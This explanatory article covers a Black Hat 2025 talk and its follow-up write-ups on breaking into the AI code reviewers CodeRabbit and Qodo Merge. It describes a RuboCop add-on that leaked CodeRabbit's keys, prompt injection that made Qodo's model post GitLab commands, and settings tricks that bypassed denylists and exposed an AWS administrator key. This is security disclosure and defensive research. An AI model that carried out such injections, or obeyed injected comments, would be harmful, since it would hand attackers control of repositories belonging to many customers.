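# Nils Amiet and Nathan Hamiel's Black Hat USA 2025 talk on old vulnerabilities in AI developer tools

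## What did the talk argue, and which tools did it examine?

"Hack to the Future: Owning AI-Powered Tools With Old School Vulns" is a computer-security talk that Nathan Hamiel and Nils Amiet gave on 7 August 2025 at Black Hat USA, an annual security conference in Las Vegas. Its subject is software that uses a large language model to help programmers write, review or document code. Hamiel and Amiet had broken into several such tools, and they argued that the weaknesses they found there were mostly ones the security trade had understood for years. ("Vulns" is slang for vulnerabilities, and "owning" a system means taking control of it.)

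Both speakers work for Kudelski Security, the cybersecurity division of the Kudelski Group. Hamiel is its senior director of research. According to the company, he also leads the track for AI, machine learning and data science on Black Hat's review board. Amiet is a security researcher and lead prototyping engineer who earlier wrote fuzzomatic, an open-source program that uses AI to test projects in the Rust programming language. Their slot ran from 10:20 to 11:00 on the Thursday morning.

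Hamiel (2025), in *Hack To The Future Slides And Content*, released the slides on the day of the talk, with a bonus section for material that had not fitted into the forty minutes. The abstract and a video recording are also public. Amiet followed up with two long technical write-ups, on CodeRabbit in August 2025 and on Qodo in January 2026, which contain most of the detail that an outsider can check.

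The research had started about a year earlier with a single tool. In *Careful Where You Code*, Amiet (2024) described several vulnerabilities in PR-Agent, an open-source code reviewer renamed Qodo Merge the following month. Kudelski's own developers were using PR-Agent at the time, according to SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025). Amiet presented the flaws that December at 38C3, a hacker congress in Hamburg. His slides, *AI Meets Git* (2024), contain an early version of the Black Hat argument that developers hear of a new AI tool, start using it on their projects, and may overlook security because everyone wants AI. After he left the stage, someone asked whether he had looked at CodeRabbit, and a few weeks later he was examining it.

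### One pull request, from installation to comment

A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, opened for review before it goes into the main code. GitLab, a rival of the code-hosting site GitHub, calls it a merge request. An AI code-review tool sends pull requests to a language model and posts the model's comments. CodeRabbit and Qodo Merge are two such tools. Qodo Merge has a hosted version called Qodo Merge Pro.

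The owner of a GitHub account makes the important decisions when installing CodeRabbit, before any pull request arrives. According to *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025), the owner picks the repositories CodeRabbit may work on and approves a list of permissions. CodeRabbit can then read and write the code, pull requests and issues (bug reports and to-do items) in those repositories. It can also read the member list, discussions and results of automated checks. Qodo Merge Pro requests almost the same permissions, according to *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026).

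A tool uses such permissions through access tokens, strings that let a program act on a service with set permissions. CodeRabbit's GitHub tokens expire within ten minutes, which limits the harm if one leaks. But CodeRabbit also holds a private key that can produce new tokens at any time, for any repository whose owner installed the tool.

When a contributor opens a pull request, CodeRabbit copies the code to its own server and reviews the changes. It also reads settings files in the repository, which let users adjust how reviews work. Qodo Merge also takes commands from comments on the pull request. On a public repository, all this text can come from a stranger. A stranger can also become a customer and supply the text through their own private repository, since CodeRabbit offered a free trial to anyone with a GitHub account.

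CodeRabbit runs other programs before or alongside the language model. It supports dozens of static analysers, which check source code for errors without running it. One of them is RuboCop, for the Ruby language. An analyser starts if the settings enable it, the change is large enough and the repository contains files of the right type. Although it does not run the code it checks, it may well load add-ons that its settings file points to, and these are themselves code.

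That is why such a program belongs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can read, change or contact. Outside a sandbox, the program can usually read the environment variables of the service that started it. Operators often keep passwords and keys in these named values.

The developer then sees a comment that summarizes the change and may include a warning about a security hole or a diagram. To produce that comment, the tool has accepted files from strangers and run programs on them, and the company operating the tool holds keys to many customers' code.

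Some of those permissions are hard to explain by code review alone, which requires a tool to read code and post comments but not to change the code. ReversingLabs, a security vendor that reported on the talk, links CodeRabbit's write access to its use of static analysers, but an analyser only needs to read code. Features that add text to the repository, such as generated documentation, would better explain the write access.

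### The argument

Hamiel and Amiet begin their abstract by saying that developers, rushing to adopt AI tools in the hope of working faster, are letting go of security practices that their field learned through painful experience. Hamiel spoke more bluntly about two weeks before the talk in an interview with The AI Summit, *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025), describing a cultural shift in which people accept "a monumental amount of risk" to get AI tools in place while nobody is quite sure yet what the benefits are.

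The first safeguard lost is the separation between what a system can trust and what it can't, which, according to the abstract, AI developer tools often erode. In a code-review service, for example, a stranger's files and the vendor's passwords can end up on the same machine with nothing between them. ReversingLabs reported that Hamiel also warned the audience that generative AI tends to mix sensitive data with harmless data, and internal data with external.

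The tools also do more than they need to, and each extra function gives attackers another thing to try. Hamiel extended this criticism to the language models themselves. SC Media reports that he called generative AI "over-scoped" because the same model that answers questions about Shakespeare also helps to write code. He would prefer specialised models for narrow jobs. His worry is reasonable in general, but it explains little about the cases with public detail. The attack on CodeRabbit used RuboCop's ability to load add-ons, and would have worked just as well if CodeRabbit had used a specialised model. The broader complaint about excess functions fits these cases much better. At both companies, the researchers got in through features of ordinary third-party software that were optional and unnecessary for commenting on a pull request.

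Security experts have long recommended least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. Hamiel said the default with AI tools is closer to "most privilege". He summarized the danger as "Anything AI can do, your attacker can do". This is almost literally true of a service that acts through tokens, because anyone who holds the token can do what the tool can.

The talk's main claim is that these conditions together make a familiar flaw more damaging. If a code checker on one programmer's laptop loads a hostile add-on, the attacker gains that laptop. If the checker instead runs on a review service's server, where the key to every customer's repositories is also stored, the same flaw gives the attacker access to all of them. The abstract goes further, saying that AI tools can create problems where there were none. This also follows, because a repository that no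 outside service can write to does not have this problem until its owner installs such a service.

In the interview, Hamiel adds that the systems are non-deterministic, meaning the same request can produce different results. This matters a lot for AI-written code, because developers may not know what they are running. It mattered much less in the attacks on CodeRabbit and Qodo Merge Pro, which worked through settings files that have the same effect every time.

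#### "Remote code execution as a service"

Hamiel argued that some AI tools offer something very like remote code execution (RCE) as a feature. RCE is an outsider's ability to run code of their choosing on someone else's machine. It is about the worst thing a security tester can find, and it normally comes from a mistake that the vendor hurries to fix. ReversingLabs reported that Hamiel described the pattern in these AI tools as "blind execution of input data", meaning that the user gives the AI data in a prompt and the system executes a query built on that data without checking it.

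CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has pushed software makers towards memory-safe languages, which rule out a class of programming errors that attackers have long used to gain RCE. The joke was aimed at people who applaud that campaign and then applaud products that allow RCE by design, which Hamiel found strange. The phrase is a little unfair to CodeRabbit, which meant to run analysers on strangers' code but had a sandbox for the purpose. Amiet learned from the company that RuboCop was somehow running outside the sandbox, which was an ordinary mistake, though a terrible one. "As a service" fits better where a tool runs whatever the model has just written without a sandbox.

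#### Almost no prompt injection

Hamiel told The AI Summit that "pretty much all" of the cases in the talk worked without prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Prompt injection dominated other sessions at the same conference.

At least one attack in the wider research did depend on manipulating the model. An early flaw in Qodo Merge let an attacker get the model to post a GitLab command, which GitLab then ran with the tool's permissions instead of the attacker's. But the attacks that exposed the most valuable keys didn't require fooling a model. Vendors therefore also have to secure the software around the model, since attackers could get in through it even if the model itself could not be misled. Hamiel similarly said that most of AI security is just application and product security, because a model does nothing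 until someone builds it into an application.

### Which tools, and which flaws

Shortly after the conference, Hamiel and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in their essay *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* that the team had targeted tools for reviewing code, generating code and writing documentation. In his note on the slides, Hamiel describes the range as reaching "far beyond AI coding assistants". The technical write-ups cover only two vendors.

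| Tool | What it is | Flaws presented by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Hosted code reviewer | RCE on a production server; leaked keys and passwords; through them, write access to customers' repositories |
| Qodo Merge | Open-source code reviewer, formerly PR-Agent | Leaked GitHub access token; excess privileges on GitLab through prompt injection |
| Qodo Merge Pro | Hosted version of Qodo Merge | Leaked administrator key for the company's cloud account |

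Amiet's January 2026 write-up also describes remote code execution on a Qodo Merge Pro server, but he didn't report that flaw to Qodo until September 2025, so it was not part of the talk.

There were certainly other tools. ReversingLabs mentions problems in "several other" products, and Marcus and Hamiel call CodeRabbit and Qodo two of the affected organisations. Amiet wrote in August 2025 that other vendors had never answered and that their products were still vulnerable, which may be why the written accounts don't name them. SC Media mentions Anthropic's Claude and GitHub Copilot as examples of the kind of assistant the talk was about, but reports no Kudelski finding against either.

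According to *Hack to the Future*, a machine-written summary from Conference Intel, Kudelski audited more than a dozen tools, including data-analysis assistants, and found vulnerabilities in every one. The summary lists SQL injection (slipping database commands into an input field) and hardcoded credentials (passwords written straight into the code) among the flaws. Neither Amiet's write-ups nor the two press reports give that count or report that every tool was vulnerable. Parts of the summary may be right, since SC Media briefly mentions credentials in public repositories, without tying them to a product, and "blind execution" of queries would fit a data-analysis assistant. But the summary also puts the talk on the first day of the briefings instead of the second, and its commentary turns "vulnerabilities" in every tool into RCE in every tool. Its claims are unconfirmed, and the public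 details cover CodeRabbit and Qodo.

The abstract's description of tools "used by millions of developers" is also hard to check. When Amiet wrote his accounts, CodeRabbit had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub and Qodo Merge Pro had more than 15,000. One installation can cover one hobbyist or a whole company, so these figures don't show how many developers were exposed.

### What the speakers advised

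Hamiel's advice to organisations is deliberately unexciting. They should first list the applications they use, because they can't protect tools they don't know about, and many AI functions arrive inside products they already own. Then they need an application or product-security programme to routinely review, test and fix software. AI makes it riskier not to have one. In the talk itself, he told teams without a mature programme to start on it that day.

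He also told them to find out where their data goes and why. According to the interview, vendors tend to log what passes through their systems to improve them, so sensitive material can end up in places the customer never considered, and some vendors may train models on it. For teams that go ahead anyway, Marcus and Hamiel describe an older rule of Hamiel's, "Refrain Restrict Trap". Under this rule, teams keep language models out of high-risk uses, limit what the models can run and reach, and monitor inputs and outputs for attacks and leaks. Their essay ends with advice from the talk to treat coding agents as "lazy, intoxicated robots".

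Only CodeRabbit could have known that one analyser was running outside its sandbox, so a customer could not have learned this from an inventory. But customers could choose which repositories to include on the installation screen, and CodeRabbit's key could not access any they left out.

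## How did one pull request expose CodeRabbit's keys?

In January 2025 Amiet opened a pull request with three files in his own private repository and let CodeRabbit review it. During the review, CodeRabbit's server sent him its passwords and keys. He was on a free trial and had no special privileges.

### From a settings file to running code

Amiet found most of what he needed in CodeRabbit's public documentation, which listed the static analysers and how users could supply settings for each. He looked for one that could also run code and picked RuboCop. CodeRabbit searched the whole repository for a RuboCop settings file and passed whatever it found to the tool.

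That file can name Ruby files for RuboCop to load and run when it starts, according to the *Extensions* page of RuboCop's manual. Programmers use this feature to add their own checks. It is not a bug in RuboCop, since the person who writes the settings usually also runs the tool. But CodeRabbit ran RuboCop on its server with settings written by a stranger.

The pull request therefore contained a settings file that named an add-on, the add-on itself, and a filler file of Ruby code long enough to trigger the analysers. The add-on collected the environment variables and sent them to a machine the researchers controlled.

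CodeRabbit had a sandbox that should have stopped this. *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs* (Giannini and Gill, 2025) describes how it works. Giannini is a product director at Google, and Gill is CodeRabbit's chief executive. CodeRabbit runs on Cloud Run, a Google service that puts two layers of isolation around each running copy of a customer's program. CodeRabbit adds a "jail" inside each copy to hold untrusted code. Google's layers did not separate RuboCop from the secrets because both were inside the same copy. Only the jail could have separated them, but RuboCop was running outside it.

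The article dates from April 2025, but the jail already existed in January. The variables that Amiet received specify a user account and a home folder for jailed programs, but RuboCop's home folder was the one belonging to root, the administrator account. This fits CodeRabbit's explanation that it had a sandbox but had failed to put RuboCop in it. Gill calls this "an oversight on our part" in CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), but doesn't explain how it happened or how long it lasted.

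### The keys on the server

CodeRabbit's review service kept many keys for its own work in environment variables. RuboCop also received these keys, although it didn't need them to check Ruby code. Amiet writes that he needed a few minutes to understand what he had.

He had the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app and an access token for its GitLab account. He also had the address, username and password of a PostgreSQL database, and a password used for encryption. He had keys for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, with separate ones for free, trial, paid and open-source users, and credentials for other outside services such as the issue tracker Jira and the database provider Pinecone.

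Even without the keys, Amiet could run any code on the server, so he could have tried to connect to the database over the internal network or disrupt the service. According to Giannini and Gill, each copy of the service handled up to eight requests at once and kept the repositories in memory. A program outside the jail might therefore have been able to read other customers' code that was under review at the same time, though Amiet doesn't mention trying this.

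### How the private key yields access tokens

A GitHub app is an identity that software uses on GitHub. Each time an account owner adds the app, GitHub records an installation with the repositories and permissions the owner approved. GitHub calls the private key "the single most valuable secret" an app has, because the app uses it to prove its identity to each of those accounts.

The app proves its identity to GitHub with a digital signature. It uses its private key to sign a short statement containing its ID number and an expiry time. GitHub checks the signature with a public key, which can't create signatures. The app can then name an installation and get an access token for it. By default, the token covers every repository and permission in that installation. An app can request less access, for example to a single repository, but someone who stole the private key could use the default.

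The thief doesn't need an account with access to the repository either. According to GitHub, only the app's permissions determine what such a token can do.

These tokens last an hour, according to GitHub, not the ten minutes Amiet gives in his write-up. The ten-minute limit in GitHub's *About JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)* applies to the signed statement. Amiet's demonstration code also sets the limit there, so he probably mixed up the two lifetimes. A leaked token would be useful for longer than he thought. The difference hardly matters to someone holding the private key, which works until the app's owner deletes it.

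GitHub recommends storing such a key in a "sign-only" key vault, which signs statements for the app but never releases the key. It allows environment variables as a weaker alternative, but warns that an intruder could read the key there and keep acting as the app. With a sign-only vault, Amiet's add-on might still have requested signatures while it ran, but he couldn't have copied the key.

After the write-up appeared, a CodeRabbit employee said on the programmers' forum Hacker News that the company used a key vault for its secrets, including this one. Another user pointed out that a vault is little help if the service then copies the key into an environment variable. Amiet had found the key in an environment variable in January.

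### What the permissions allowed

The write-up lists the same permissions as CodeRabbit's setup guide, *Integrate with GitHub.com*. The most dangerous was "Contents", which covers a repository's files and history.

| Permission | Level in 2025 | What someone with the key could do |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Read and write | Copy private code, change files, rewrite the history, replace releases |
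| Pull requests and issues | Read and write | Open, edit and comment in CodeRabbit's name |
| Commit statuses | Read and write | Mark a change as having passed or failed a check |
| Actions, checks, discussions, members | Read | See test results, conversations and who belongs to an organisation |
| Workflows | None | Nothing: GitHub rejects changes to workflow files |

Releases are the packaged versions of a program that a project offers for download. According to GitHub, write access to a repository's contents is enough to delete a release file, and Amiet notes that an attacker could put malware in its place. Users would then download the malware from the project's official page. Security people call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches users through a supplier they trust. Maintainers can now defend against it by locking a release when they publish it, so that nobody can alter its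 files afterwards. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) announced this option, which was not generally available in January 2025.

Workflow files hold instructions for GitHub Actions, the system that builds and tests code automatically, often with its own passwords. Changing these files requires a separate GitHub permission, which CodeRabbit lacked. An attacker could still change what some workflows do, for example by editing a script that a workflow runs from elsewhere in the repository. Amiet says write access could help an attacker exploit a workflow that was already vulnerable.

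That limit no longer applies, because CodeRabbit now also requests write access to workflow files so that its AI agents can repair failing automated jobs. The company says it never uses this permission in installations that only do reviews. But anyone who stole the key today could use the permission in every account whose owner has approved it.

### Were there really a million repositories?

The title of Amiet's write-up includes the phrase "Write Access on 1M Repositories". He took the number from CodeRabbit's website, which advertised a million repositories "in review". He writes that this count probably includes repositories on GitLab and on customers' own servers. The GitHub key opens none of those. The stolen GitLab token might have opened some, but he doesn't report testing it. ReversingLabs repeated the figure as a count of GitHub repositories alone.

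The GitHub app's count of more than 80,000 installations is firmer than the figure of a million repositories. Each installation covers at least one repository, so the key could give access to at least 80,000. A million would require an average of about 12 per installation, which is quite possible for companies but less so for hobbyists on a free plan. Both figures come from an article published in August, seven months after Amiet had the key, and a fast-growing service probably had fewer customers in January.

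So the true number was probably between tens of thousands and a million. The exact figure makes little difference to how serious the flaw was, because a malicious release of one popular open-source project could have harmed far more people than a thousand abandoned repositories. An attacker could also look up an organisation's installation by name without going through the whole list.

### What the researchers did

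The researchers did much less on the server than the title suggests. They listed a few directories and read a couple of files to confirm the impact. They looked for the source code of CodeRabbit's application but found only the built version. They stopped there because customers were using the machine.

They used the GitHub key to go through "a couple" of installations and check that their method worked. Going through all of them would have taken thousands of requests in CodeRabbit's name, and might have used up its GitHub quota and disrupted the service. CodeRabbit reviews its own code with its product, so they also looked up the company's installation and listed the names of its private repositories. Amiet explains how an attacker could have copied these repositories, but doesn't say that he did.

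He showed that his code ran, that the secrets leaked, and that GitHub accepted the stolen key. He didn't report changing anyone's files or logging in to the database. The claim of write access is based on the key's permissions, which are good evidence because GitHub enforces them exactly.

### The AI noticed

Meanwhile, CodeRabbit's language model reviewed the pull request as usual. It posted a comment correctly warning of a critical security risk, but the service ran the code anyway.

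Amiet correctly attributes this to the application not recognizing that the code was running on its own production system, but the design of the service explains more. The model's job was to write a comment, and nothing it wrote affected whether RuboCop started. Its warning went to the person who had opened the pull request, in this case the attacker.

Requiring the model's approval before running the analysers would have been a poor substitute for a sandbox, because a model that detects one hostile file may miss another, and an attacker on a free trial can keep trying.

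### Two accounts of the disclosure

Kudelski reported the flaw on 24 January 2025, and CodeRabbit acknowledged it the same day. According to CodeRabbit, its staff confirmed the problem and disabled RuboCop within one hour, then replaced all the relevant keys and passwords within three hours. The stolen GitHub key would otherwise have kept working even after the flaw was fixed. They moved RuboCop into the sandbox within 12 hours.

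In Amiet's timeline, CodeRabbit confirmed the fix on 30 January, six days after the report. This is compatible with CodeRabbit's account if the company fixed the flaw on the first day and told Kudelski the following week. Only CodeRabbit can confirm how many hours the fix took, but Amiet agrees that the company responded quickly and praises it for that.

In April, Giannini and Gill named RuboCop as one of the tools for which sandboxing is "especially critical", but didn't mention that CodeRabbit had been running it without a sandbox three months earlier. The flaw became public on 7 August, when Amiet presented it at Black Hat. He and CodeRabbit both published accounts on 19 August.

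CodeRabbit wrote "No customer data was accessed" under the headline of its account, but further down it reported only that its investigation had found "no evidence" of access to customer data or of malicious activity. The weaker claim is more credible, because even the researchers probably saw some customer information, if only repository names, since the code they used to go through installations lists the repositories in each.

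Someone else may have found the flaw before the researchers and used it with less restraint. RuboCop's add-on feature was in its manual, and a free trial was enough to try it. To rule out earlier misuse, CodeRabbit would have needed records of what had run on its servers and of every use of the GitHub key, including from machines outside the company. The company didn't say in its statement which records it checked or how far back they went. Neither account contains any sign of an earlier attack.

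### Keeping analysers away from secrets

Amiet considers it hopeless to stop every analyser from running hostile code. Any update to an analyser could open a new way in, and by June 2026 CodeRabbit supported 53 analysers, according to its *Tools configuration reference*. He recommends assuming that an attacker will get code to run, and leaving nothing worth stealing within that code's reach. The analyser should run in isolation, with only the files it needs and none of the service's environment variables.

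He would also limit outgoing traffic to an approved list of addresses, or block it entirely for tools that do not need the internet. This second line of defence would have stopped the add-on from sending the variables straight to the researchers' machine. It would not be enough on its own, because an analyser's findings also leave the sandbox, and an attacker might hide a password among them.

CodeRabbit says it audited all its services after the report and found no other tool running outside the sandbox. It added automatic checks that block any new deployment outside it. The company also restricted RuboCop. According to its current guide to the tool, *RuboCop*, the service accepts 15 named add-ons and skips RuboCop if a settings file specifies anything else.

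Some reviews need a credential, for instance to fetch a private software package. In the conference slides *LLMs Behind Bars*, CodeRabbit engineer Pai assumes that anything inside a sandbox can leak, and suggests giving the sandbox a fake credential. A separate program outside the sandbox would swap in the real one as each request leaves. Anyone who stole the fake credential could not use it elsewhere.

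Google has since built much of Amiet's advice into Cloud Run, the platform CodeRabbit uses. In *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes*, Pei and Block (2026) announced a preview of sandboxes that cannot read the service's environment variables or, by default, send outgoing traffic. Code in a sandbox can still read the surrounding program's files, including any keys saved in them.

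## Why did Qodo Merge need repeated fixes?

In August 2024 Amiet published two flaws in PR-Agent, the tool that became Qodo Merge a month later. Each let a stranger use the tool's permissions by writing a comment on someone else's project. The company's first two attempts to fix the more serious flaw blocked only the exact comments he had shown it, and he got around both. He then found the same weakness in the hosted version, where it exposed a key to the company's cloud account.

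### Commands in the tool's own comments

Users can ask Qodo Merge a question by commenting on a merge request. The tool copied the question straight into its prompt and posted the model's answer as another comment. Anyone can comment on a public GitLab project, so a stranger could use prompt injection to choose what the tool posted.

That could do harm because GitLab treats some comment lines that start with a slash as commands, called quick actions, and runs them with the permissions of whoever posted the comment, in this case Qodo Merge. If its access token had a developer's or maintainer's role, the stranger could close a merge request, rename it, lock its discussion or redirect it to a different branch of the code.

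The attacker could also approve a merge request, but not merge it. GitLab runs the merge command only if it receives the identifier of the latest change as a separate value alongside the comment. GitLab's website sends this identifier when someone clicks the merge button, but Qodo Merge never sent it, and the attacker controlled only the comment's text. A forged approval is still useful because some projects require a certain number of approvals before anyone can merge.

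### A setting that gave away the token

The second flaw was in how Qodo Merge handled its settings and didn't involve the model. Users could change a setting by writing its name and a new value in a comment. This was meant for passing options to a command, but it worked for every setting, including the web addresses the tool used for GitHub, GitLab and OpenAI. An attacker could replace GitHub's address with that of their own server, and the tool would then send that server the access token it normally sent to GitHub. The attacker could hide the instruction in a part of the comment that the website doesn't display, so a maintainer would see only an ordinary question.

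Many projects ran the tool through GitHub Actions, which creates a temporary token for each run. The token expires when the run ends, or after 24 hours at most. But as Amiet explained at 38C3, the run can't end while the tool is waiting for a reply from the attacker's server, so the attacker could use the token before replying.

The tool's installation guide told projects to give this token write access to their code. Leaving out the guide's list of permissions could be even riskier, because GitHub repositories created before about 2023 gave such tokens broad write access by default. The developers of Laos, a blockchain project, had left the list out, perhaps as a precaution. Amiet built a simplified copy of their build process and showed that an attacker with a stolen token could alter a build script and start a build. The altered script then captured the login for Docker Hub, a site that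 distributes packaged software. An attacker could have used that login to publish malware under the project's name.

The two flaws are catalogued as CVE-2024-51355 and CVE-2024-51356. Amiet searched GitHub and found more than 150 projects that ran the tool through GitHub Actions. Examples on his slides included the Autoware self-driving software, the scientific library OpenMS, the developer tools Tyk and Nhost, and a repository of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He listed AutoGPT, a popular AI project, among those affected "to a lesser extent". These projects had a vulnerable set-up, but he doesn't report any attacks on them.

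### Six weeks of unanswered reports

Amiet first contacted the company, which was then named CodiumAI, in mid-July 2024 (18 July according to his blog post, 15 July according to his slides). The main developer gave him the email address of the person in charge of security. Amiet sent the report there and heard nothing. He tried three other people, then the main developer again, and on 31 July he warned all four that he would publish. A final warning on the social network X didn't help either, and he published on 29 August.

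A code change that month had stopped his demonstration from working, apparently by accident, but by November it worked again. On 29 December he told the audience at 38C3 that the flaws were still there. The company had changed its name to Qodo by then, and his last slide of advice included the line "Changing your product and company's name is not a valid patching strategy". In the talk's abstract, he also complained that security researchers had no proper way to contact the developers.

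Qodo responded publicly in early 2025. It said it had answered Amiet's first report by email "right away", but admitted that it should have kept trying to reach him. Qodo may mean the main developer's reply, which is the only one in Amiet's timeline. The company set up a dedicated address for security reports, and Amiet had no trouble getting a response to his next big finding.

Qodo's account of the risk is less convincing. It said the flaws affected only open-source projects and required "specific access" to a repository. On a public project, that access was the ability to comment. Qodo conceded in the same statement that employees of its business customers could have tried prompt injection on their own company's projects. Amiet had warned in 2024 that a rogue employee could gain extra permissions this way.

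Qodo also pointed out that one of the attacks worked only with GPT-4, while its default model had been Claude for over three months. Qodo presumably meant the GitLab attack, since the settings flaw worked with any model. Changing the model may block one prompt, but an attacker could still write another.

The actual fix for the GitLab flaw was better than that because it doesn't rely on the model to resist manipulation. Qodo changed the program so that an answer can't start with a slash, whatever the model writes. Amiet had recommended something similar at 38C3, and his later write-up doesn't describe any way around Qodo's fix.

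### Sixteen forbidden names

Qodo addressed the settings flaw with a denylist, as Amiet had suggested in August 2024. A denylist blocks specific inputs and allows everything else. Qodo's blocked comments containing any of 16 names, including the names of settings for web addresses, private keys and access tokens.

The 16 names don't include the setting for OpenAI's web address, which Amiet had identified as a way to steal an OpenAI key. Qodo described its change as expanding an existing list, so an older entry may have covered that setting. Amiet also found a more general way to bypass the list.

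Qodo Merge keeps its settings in Dynaconf, a Python library. Dynaconf normally stores a value unchanged, but if the value starts with certain markers, Dynaconf processes it first. It can turn text into a group of settings, or evaluate an expression and store the result, so that 2 + 2 becomes 4. This is convenient for developers who write their own settings files, but Qodo Merge also passed Dynaconf values that strangers had written in comments.

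The denylist checked the comment before Dynaconf processed it. Amiet therefore replaced the entire group of GitHub settings with a new one containing his server's address, instead of changing GitHub's address directly. The forbidden name no longer appeared in the form that the filter blocked, but once Dynaconf processed the value, the tool again sent its token to his server.

Amiet's new comment also copied the token into a setting for the user's token. Qodo's second fix blocked that step by adding one name to the denylist. Amiet replaced the step with an expression that changed the stored settings directly, and attached the expression to a setting with a made-up name that no denylist would contain. He says this "cat and mouse game could have continued forever".

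Replacing the denylist with a list of permitted inputs, as is usually advised, would have stopped the made-up name but probably not the attack. As long as Dynaconf evaluated what strangers wrote, an attacker could put an expression with the same effect in the value of a permitted setting, so checking names was the wrong defense.

Qodo removed this cause in spring 2025 by turning off Dynaconf's processing of special values, so an expression in a comment remained ordinary text. The denylist was still necessary because a comment can name GitHub's address and give a new one without using an expression.

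Dynaconf's own behaviour later received a CVE number too. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-33154* (2026), versions before 3.2.13 evaluated expressions in settings without a sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33154* (2026) explains that an attacker who can influence the settings could use this to run commands on the machine. Its examples are environment variables and configuration files, which outsiders can't usually change. A safer library would have helped, but Qodo had also made its program's settings far easier to reach by choosing to accept them from strangers' comments.

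### The administrator's key

Amiet reported his second bypass and moved on. He then noticed the hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, whose customers all depended on Qodo's own servers and keys.

Qodo Merge Pro has a command that posts its current settings as a comment. To keep secrets out of the comment, the program left out settings whose names suggested they were sensitive, such as those containing "key", "secret" or "token". This filter, too, checked the names of settings but did not check their values.

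Customers can also put a settings file in their repository. Amiet used his to change a setting that holds extra instructions for writing a list of changes. He gave it a value that Dynaconf replaced with the running program's environment variables. When he asked for the settings, the tool posted all of those variables, because nothing in the setting's name suggested a secret.

One of them was a key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud platform that Qodo used. Amiet checked the key's permissions and found that it belonged to a user called Administrator, in a group called Administrators, with a standard policy that allows access to every service and resource in the account. Someone with this key could read the passwords stored in the account, change or delete its servers, and run up charges on Qodo's bill. Amiet doesn't say what Qodo Merge Pro needed the key for, but it's hard to think of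 a reason for a code reviewer to have full control of a cloud account. If Qodo had followed the principle of least privilege and given the key only the permissions the reviewer needed, a leak would have exposed only the few functions it used.

He reported the leak in April 2025, and the next day Qodo fixed the hosted version by turning off Dynaconf's special values. Users of the open-source version got the fix on 17 May, in version 0.29. The Black Hat talk that August included the leak, and ReversingLabs mentioned it in its report.

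### A second route to the same key

While writing up the research after the talk, Amiet returned to Dynaconf's website and noticed that Dynaconf could load settings from Python files, which are programs. A customer's settings file could tell Dynaconf to load another file from the server, and a new Qodo feature for answering questions about documentation briefly copied a repository of the customer's choice to that server. Amiet used the two features at the same time to make the server run a Python file he had written.

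This attack worked on his second attempt and gave him remote code execution on the production server of Qodo's GitHub app, which was more direct access than the April leak. The earlier fix had turned off special values, the cause of the earlier attacks, but loading another file is a separate feature of Dynaconf. Customers could still use that and other powerful features of the library through their settings files.

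His program sent him the server's environment variables, and he was surprised to find the same AWS key. Qodo had not replaced the key in the five months since his first report, and it still had administrator rights. The key had therefore still worked when Hamiel and Amiet described its leak at Black Hat.

The April fix stopped the server from giving out the key, but it did not disable existing copies. Amiet had one, and Qodo's tool had also posted the key in a GitHub comment. Disabling leaked copies requires replacing the key, which is called secret rotation. CodeRabbit says it did this within hours. Amiet advises companies to assume that attackers have any leaked secret, even if the person who found it is honest. They should also replace any other secrets it gives access to, and an administrator's key may give access to many.

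Amiet reported the new flaw in September 2025. Qodo fixed it quickly and this time rotated the key. The company replaced Dynaconf's standard file loader with its own, which keeps the ordinary features but doesn't let a settings file load other files. According to Amiet, by October 2025 Qodo had fixed all the flaws he describes.

Qodo used its own AI reviewer on at least some of this work. Qodo's *pr_agent_accepted_suggestions* (2025) includes a change from 21 October that restricted how the program loads a repository's settings. With an older version of Dynaconf, the program would have silently loaded them without the new restrictions. The AI reviewer suggested at least logging a warning, then found a mistake in the warning code that would have caused a crash. The developers accepted both suggestions, which were useful, although a warning still leaves the program unprotected when it runs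 with the older version.

### Did the key reach production systems?

After the September report, Qodo told Amiet that the AWS key belonged to a development-only environment with no customer data. He replied with the names of the servers and stored secrets that the key could list. Seven secrets and one server had "prod" in their names, which suggested to him that development and production might overlap. Qodo answered that these were misnamed.

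That's possible, since companies do reuse and mislabel things. Amiet doesn't report opening any of the secrets, so he couldn't tell whether they worked in production. Still, eight misleading names would be hard to explain. Qodo's answer also doesn't mention that, by Amiet's account, he took the key in September from the GitHub app's production server. Even if the key opened only a development account, Qodo had put a key with full control of that account on a server that ran code for customers.

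The dispute affects one of Amiet's larger claims, that the AWS key alone would have let an attacker take over production systems and change customers' repositories. If Qodo is right about the account, that claim is wrong, or at least unproven.

The September flaw was serious whichever side is right. Amiet ran code on the server that handled customers' pull requests, and that server needed access to their repositories. An attacker there could have read and changed customers' code without using the AWS key, with much the same access as someone who held CodeRabbit's key. Amiet doesn't report touching any customer's repository.

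In *Our response to a recent vulnerability disclosure*, Qodo confirms a flaw of this kind in its "Git integration" and says the researcher accessed sensitive credentials, which the company then replaced. The statement is undated and doesn't name the researcher, but it fits the September report. Qodo says it had found no sign of an attack or of access to customer data "at this stage of our investigation", and that it had hired an outside security firm. It doesn't mention that one of the credentials had leaked before. In a later post about its plans for 2026, Qodo repeats that it has no sign of an attack and says it is hiring full-time application-security staff.

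According to both posts, users don't need to do anything. This is true for customers of the hosted version, because Qodo updates its own servers. But people who run the open-source version themselves get a fix only when they install a newer release, and Amiet had warned in 2024 that some projects were tied to old releases. Qodo has handed the open-source project, PR-Agent, over to a community-owned organisation, a change that Real Python dates to 2026.

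## How was the talk reported, and is AI the cause of these flaws?

Most coverage came from the trade press, which treated the talk as one example of a larger problem with AI security. SC Media included it in an article on three Black Hat talks and a panel discussion, and concluded that the rush into AI had made people forget 25 years of security lessons. The other two talks, by researchers from Nvidia and the security company Zenity, were largely about manipulating language models. The article doesn't make clear that Hamiel and Amiet's talk mostly wasn't.

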